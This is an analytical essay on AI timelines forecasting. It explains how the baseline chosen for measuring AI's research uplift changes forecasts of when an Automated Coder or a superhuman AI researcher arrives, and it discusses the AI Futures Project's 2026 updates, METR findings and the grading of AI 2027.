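If a laboratory stopped hiring juniors, its average output per person would rise even if nobody worked faster. Suppose half of its staff are senior researchers who each produce twice as much as a junior. If the juniors leave and the laboratory doesn't replace them, output per person rises by a third, while total output falls by a third. Following the same employees over time would avoid this error, but they also gain experience, so some of their improvement would have happened without AI.

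## What the choice of baseline does to a forecast

Many forecasts begin with a human-only path, the imagined course of research if AI did none of the work. The forecaster estimates how long a milestone would take on that path and divides by the speedup they expect from AI. If people alone would need six years, and AI makes research three times as fast throughout, the milestone is two years away.

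Nobody can observe the human-only path, so forecasters usually estimate it from the recent trend, which already includes some help from AI. Suppose AI makes research 1.2x as fast today as it would be with no AI, and at today's pace a milestone is five years off. Suppose also that future AI will make research 3x as fast as it would be with no AI. Five years at today's pace bring as much progress as six years without AI (5 × 1.2), so with the future AI the milestone would take two years (6 ÷ 3). A forecaster who divides five by three gets 1.67 years, four months too soon.

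The mistake counts AI's present help twice, once in the trend and again in the 3x. The forecaster could also avoid it by keeping the five years and converting the multiplier to today's baseline. Future research will be 2.5 times as fast as today's (3 ÷ 1.2), and five years divided by 2.5 is again two years.

The error grows as AI contributes more. If today's trend included a 1.7x speedup from AI, five years at today's pace would equal 8.5 human-only years. The correct forecast would then be 2.8 years, but the careless forecaster would still say 1.67.

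Since the speedup rises gradually, real models add up progress period by period instead of dividing the total by a single multiplier. If the speedup is 1.2x in the first year, 2x in the second and 3x after that, the first two years cover 3.2 of the six human-only years, and the remaining 2.8 take about 11 months. The milestone therefore arrives after 2.9 years. Starting from five human-only years by mistake would give 2.6 years.

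Division also ignores growth in staff and computing power. Six years without AI would include six years of that growth, but a laboratory that reaches the same point in two years has only two years of it. Cotra makes the related point that at Anthropic, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner while the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Division therefore tends to give too early a date, unless the multiplier already allows for these effects.

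### A correction to the AI Futures Model

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project corrected a related error in its own model of when an Automated Coder will arrive. An Automated Coder is an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of the model extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, to the length an Automated Coder would need. It then calculated how much effective compute this would take.

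That step requires knowing how fast effective compute grew while the time horizon rose. The model used the growth rate from the human-only path, which was easier to simulate. This caused little error when AI barely helped with research, but the forecasters believe AI has now begun to speed up progress noticeably.

A hypothetical example shows the direction of the error. If effective compute grows tenfold a year with a 1.2x speedup from AI, it would grow about 6.8-fold a year without AI. For a milestone five years away on the present trend, the model should require 100,000 times as much effective compute, but with the human-only rate it would require about 15,000 times as much. The model then simulated progress with AI's help towards a target that was too low, so its forecasts for the Automated Coder were too early.

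### Extrapolating the uplift

The same August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), introduced a forecast based on coding uplift, the speedup that AI gives to software work. Its simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, and it has three parameters:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log2[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

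Daniel Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the uplift when an Automated Coder arrives at 20x. Uplift minus 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028, counting from August 2026.

His 2x is a compromise. He treated the 1.04x from METR's second trial as roughly a lower bound, and considered the 4x from Anthropic's staff survey and a private estimate by Greenblatt of 1.7x for all research labor. The full AI Futures Model gives an uplift of 32x at an Automated Coder, but the forecasters think this is somewhat too high because the model doesn't account for AI doing coding tasks less efficiently than people. Using 32x would add three and a half months.

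The formula only works if the uplift is measured against no AI. If Kokotajlo's 2x were measured against older tools that already made engineers 1.3x as productive, the uplift over no AI would be 2.6x. Uplift minus 1 would then be 1.6 instead of 1, and the wait would fall from 21 months to 18. If the 20x were also measured against the older tools, it would become 26x over no AI, and the wait would be about 20 months.

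Kokotajlo's 2x probably means uplift over no AI, because the evidence he cites mostly uses that comparison. No AI is also the natural baseline for the 20x. The definition of an Automated Coder compares a company that has lost its engineers with one that has stopped using AI for coding, so older AI tools aren't part of the comparison.

The table shows the wait in months for other values of the present uplift and the doubling time, with the 20x unchanged.

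| Coding uplift now | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 31 | 44 | 71 |
| 1.5x | 18 | 26 | 42 |
| 2x | 15 | 21 | 34 |
| 2.6x | 12 | 18 | 29 |
| 4x | 9 | 13 | 21 |

The zero point matters most when the uplift is small. With a five-month doubling time, raising the present uplift by a tenth brings the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder forward by about one month if the starting figure is 2x, but by nine months if it is 1.04x. This sensitivity was a bigger problem for users of the method in 2024 or 2025 than it is now.

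### The doubling time has a zero point too

The doubling time is based on the rise in uplift from 1.25x to 4x in Anthropic's staff surveys. If the baseline is no AI, uplift minus 1 doubled 3.6 times over that period. If the baseline is tools that already gave a 1.1x speedup, uplift rose from 1.14x to 3.64x, and uplift minus 1 doubled 4.3 times.

This complicates Kokotajlo's defence of the surveys. He accepts that the staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that uplift minus 1 still doubled more than three times unless the bias grew a lot between the surveys. That is right if people always exaggerate the gain by the same proportion, so that they report a true gain of 20% as 25% and a true gain of 240% as 300%. If they instead exaggerate the whole multiplier by a tenth, the true multipliers are 1.14x and 3.64x, and uplift minus 1 has grown faster than the surveys suggest.

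A change of baseline between the surveys would have the opposite effect. The 4x was explicitly a comparison with no AI. If the earlier respondents were comparing with tools that already gave a 1.1x speedup, their 1.25x would be about 1.38x over no AI, and the rise to 4x would be only three doublings. Lengthening Kokotajlo's doubling time in the same proportion, from five months to six, would move his Automated Coder forecast about four months later.

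Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time is already cautious, since the surveys imply three and a half months even after the adjustment for Mythos Preview. He chose a longer time partly because Lifland and Greenblatt both had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

### Three forecasters and three methods

The full AI Futures Model does not assume a constant doubling time. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that reaches 100% at a finite level of capability, so uplift grows faster than exponentially as an Automated Coder gets close. The model also accounts for growth in computing power and staff, and AI's effect on the pace of research. Kokotajlo's median from this version was October 2027, seven months earlier than the simple formula's, according to a reader who quoted his forecast page in the comments at the AI Futures Project.

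Kokotajlo gives this method 49.9% of the weight in his overall forecast. The rest goes to two methods that extrapolate time horizons and the leading AI company's revenue. All three forecasters prefer uplift because they have a better idea of how much uplift an Automated Coder would bring than of its time horizon or its maker's revenue, though they concede that time horizons are easier to measure.

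The revenue method relies on the observation that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It does not require an estimate of what would have happened without AI, but revenue measures coding ability less directly. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers. Readers of the update added that some of 2026's revenue came from trial projects and from deals financed by suppliers.

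With Kokotajlo's parameters, the three methods gave almost the same date. He took this as a reason to be slightly more confident, since he had guessed the parameters before working out the results. Lifland had looked at the results of the simple uplift formula before choosing his own parameters. The agreement between Kokotajlo's dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three methods feed into the same model of how research speeds up.

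The table shows when each forecaster expected the Automated Coder to arrive. The forecasters used their judgment to adjust the model's output and assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The table also includes two parameters for research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

| | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | January 2027 | January 2027 | June 2027 |
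| 50% chance by | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| 90% chance by | April 2030 | January 2050 | October 2070 |
| Rate at which AI's research taste improves (model units) | 3 | 2.69 | 2.3 |
| Taste of the best researchers relative to the median | 4x | 4.35x | 4x |

Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's date. Lifland chose a later date to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

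Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are 26 months apart, whereas confusing a no-AI baseline with one that includes tools worth a 1.3x speedup moves Kokotajlo's date by only three months. The baseline is therefore a modest source of error in this forecast. It matters more when a forecaster has to interpret someone else's number.

### How far one number can move a forecast

Greenblatt gave an example in April 2026, writing for Redwood Research about Anthropic's 4x survey result. His median forecast put the Automated Coder four years away. If he came to believe that the 4x was a true serial labor acceleration, he would tentatively shorten that to 1.3 years. He would also shorten his median for AI that matches people across all AI research from five years to two and a half.

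These changes are much larger than the three-parameter formula implies. Greenblatt's own guess for research engineering was 1.75x. Going from 1.75x to 4x raises uplift minus 1 from 0.75 to 3, which is two doublings and saves ten months at Kokotajlo's rate. Greenblatt says faster progress accounts for little of the change in his forecast. A true 4x would mainly convince him that present models were much closer to automating research than he had thought. It would presumably also convince him that uplift had been growing quickly, and a shorter doubling time brings every later milestone forward.

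So 2.7 years of Greenblatt's forecast depended on what Anthropic's staff had in mind when they answered. If they were thinking only of their current tasks, he had no reason to move his forecast.

Similarly, in December 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed back its forecast for fully automated coding by three to five years, in large part because its new model assumed smaller speedups before coding is fully automated. Changes to the model affected the forecast more than anything the forecasters had observed since their previous one. About three months later, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

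### Whether anyone can measure uplift well enough

A sceptic can object that uplift is too poorly measured to base a forecast on. Measurements in 2026 ranged from 1.04x in METR's trial of new developers to 4x in Anthropic's survey. With a five-month doubling time, the wait in the table of waiting times is 44 months starting from 1.04x and 13 months starting from 4x.

Kwa answers, in the METR note that introduced his simpler forecasting model, that time horizons are worse. One parameter in the AI Futures Model sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing it could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and Kwa suspects that nobody can settle its value because the time horizon is too poorly defined. It isn't clear how long a task an Automated Coder should be able to complete, or whether any finite length is enough.

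Kwa left out time horizons and started from a guess that AI could do between a quarter and a half of research tasks in January 2026. In his model, that means an uplift between 1.33x and 2x. With a five-month doubling time, the three-parameter formula gives a wait of 29 months for the lower uplift and 21 months for the higher one, a far narrower range than 2028 to 2049.

That comparison favors uplift because it holds the doubling time fixed, whereas the range for time horizons comes from varying the shape of the trend. In an online discussion of Kwa's note, a critic doubted that uplift could give much tighter forecasts than time horizons, because there was so little evidence about uplift's present level or trend. The critic found it more plausible that uplift would do as well or slightly better, and thought better data might change this within a year or two. Kwa's argument still seems right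 about the endpoint, since whether an Automated Coder means 20x or 32x changes the forecast by only a few months.

A reader of the August update raised a different problem in the comments at the AI Futures Project. An AI that greatly multiplies a programmer's output might still produce nothing without the programmer. The reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift is a reasonable proxy for how close AI is to doing all of the coding. The reader then described two ways this proxy could fail. The best programmers might get far beyond 32x while managers were still unwilling to do without them, or managers might start giving work directly to AI well before 32x. These cases suggest combining uplift with evidence of how much AI does unsupervised.

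### Grading *AI 2027*

The zero point also affects how forecasters judge past predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. With more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75%. The scenario had coding fully automated at the start of 2027, so at 75% of its pace the date becomes mid-2027.

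Uplift was much further behind than most of the other measures. In August the AI Futures Project explained that this was partly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. It considers this a real way the world was behind schedule, but one that doesn't fit well with grading by pace.

The choice of baseline can change how a forecast is graded. The scenario has AI speeding up research 1.13x in April 2025 and 1.30x in December. Suppose the true figures were 1.03x and 1.20x. The multiplier rose by 0.17 in both cases, so one grader could say that it grew exactly as fast as predicted. Another could measure from the scenario's April level and say that the true multiplier had covered only 0.07 of the predicted 0.17 rise, or about 40%. A third could look at the multiplier minus 1, which more than doubled in the scenario but rose nearly sevenfold in reality,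 and conclude that it grew much faster than predicted.

The second method is best for judging how late the scenario is running, because the date of a milestone depends on the level AI has reached. The third is better for extrapolating growth, but its result depends heavily on whether the starting figure was 1.03x or 1.06x, a difference that no survey or trial could have detected in 2025.

### The November revision

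*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) came out less than three months after the same forecasters' August update. METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The forecasters took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up overall progress by 1.7x relative to historical levels. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, a speedup that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance.

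All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments slow development substantially. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

In November they calculated that a 1.7x speedup puts the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August they had estimated that progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The August estimate combined many measures, and the world was somewhat behind on most of them. The November calculation considers only how much AI speeds up progress. The reversal is more striking because this had been one of the measures on which the world was furthest behind.

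Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labor uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained per index point, using the staff's reports | December 2027 |
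| The same, assuming no meaningful automation a year earlier | July 2027 |
| Keep only the full model's simulations with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The fourth and fifth rows use the same method with different starting points. If AI was already helping a year ago, the uplift has grown more slowly since then than if it started from nothing, and the forecast is five months later. The date in the last row moved later too when the forecasters kept only simulations that also had a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026, because the speedup grew more slowly in those simulations than in most of the ones that reached 1.7x.

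The earlier pace in METR's comparison also includes some help from AI. Mowshowitz gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's researchers already had AI tools. If those tools made progress 1.1x as fast, a 1.7x speedup over that period is about 1.87x over no AI. A forecaster who divides a human-only timeline by 1.7 would then forecast a time about 10% too long. METR's estimate is much more uncertain than that. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x, and says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

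Using Cotra's new estimate in the three-parameter formula would move the date for an Automated Coder from May 2028 to April 2027. Kokotajlo's August values imply a coding uplift of about 2.5x by November, while Cotra roughly estimates that explaining METR's finding requires a labor uplift of 10x. At 10x, uplift minus 1 has to double only once more to reach the level of an Automated Coder, which would take about five months at Kokotajlo's rate. Cotra's figure covers all research labor, so the uplift for coding alone could be higher, but she considers the figure very uncertain.

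Davidson also moved strongly towards earlier dates. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he writes that AI is already speeding up research much more than he had expected and is improving faster, so full automation is closer and approaching more quickly. He is less sure what is causing the speedup. It could be a larger coding uplift than he expected, or AI that is better at the rest of research. A forecast that extrapolates only coding uplift would miss the second cause.
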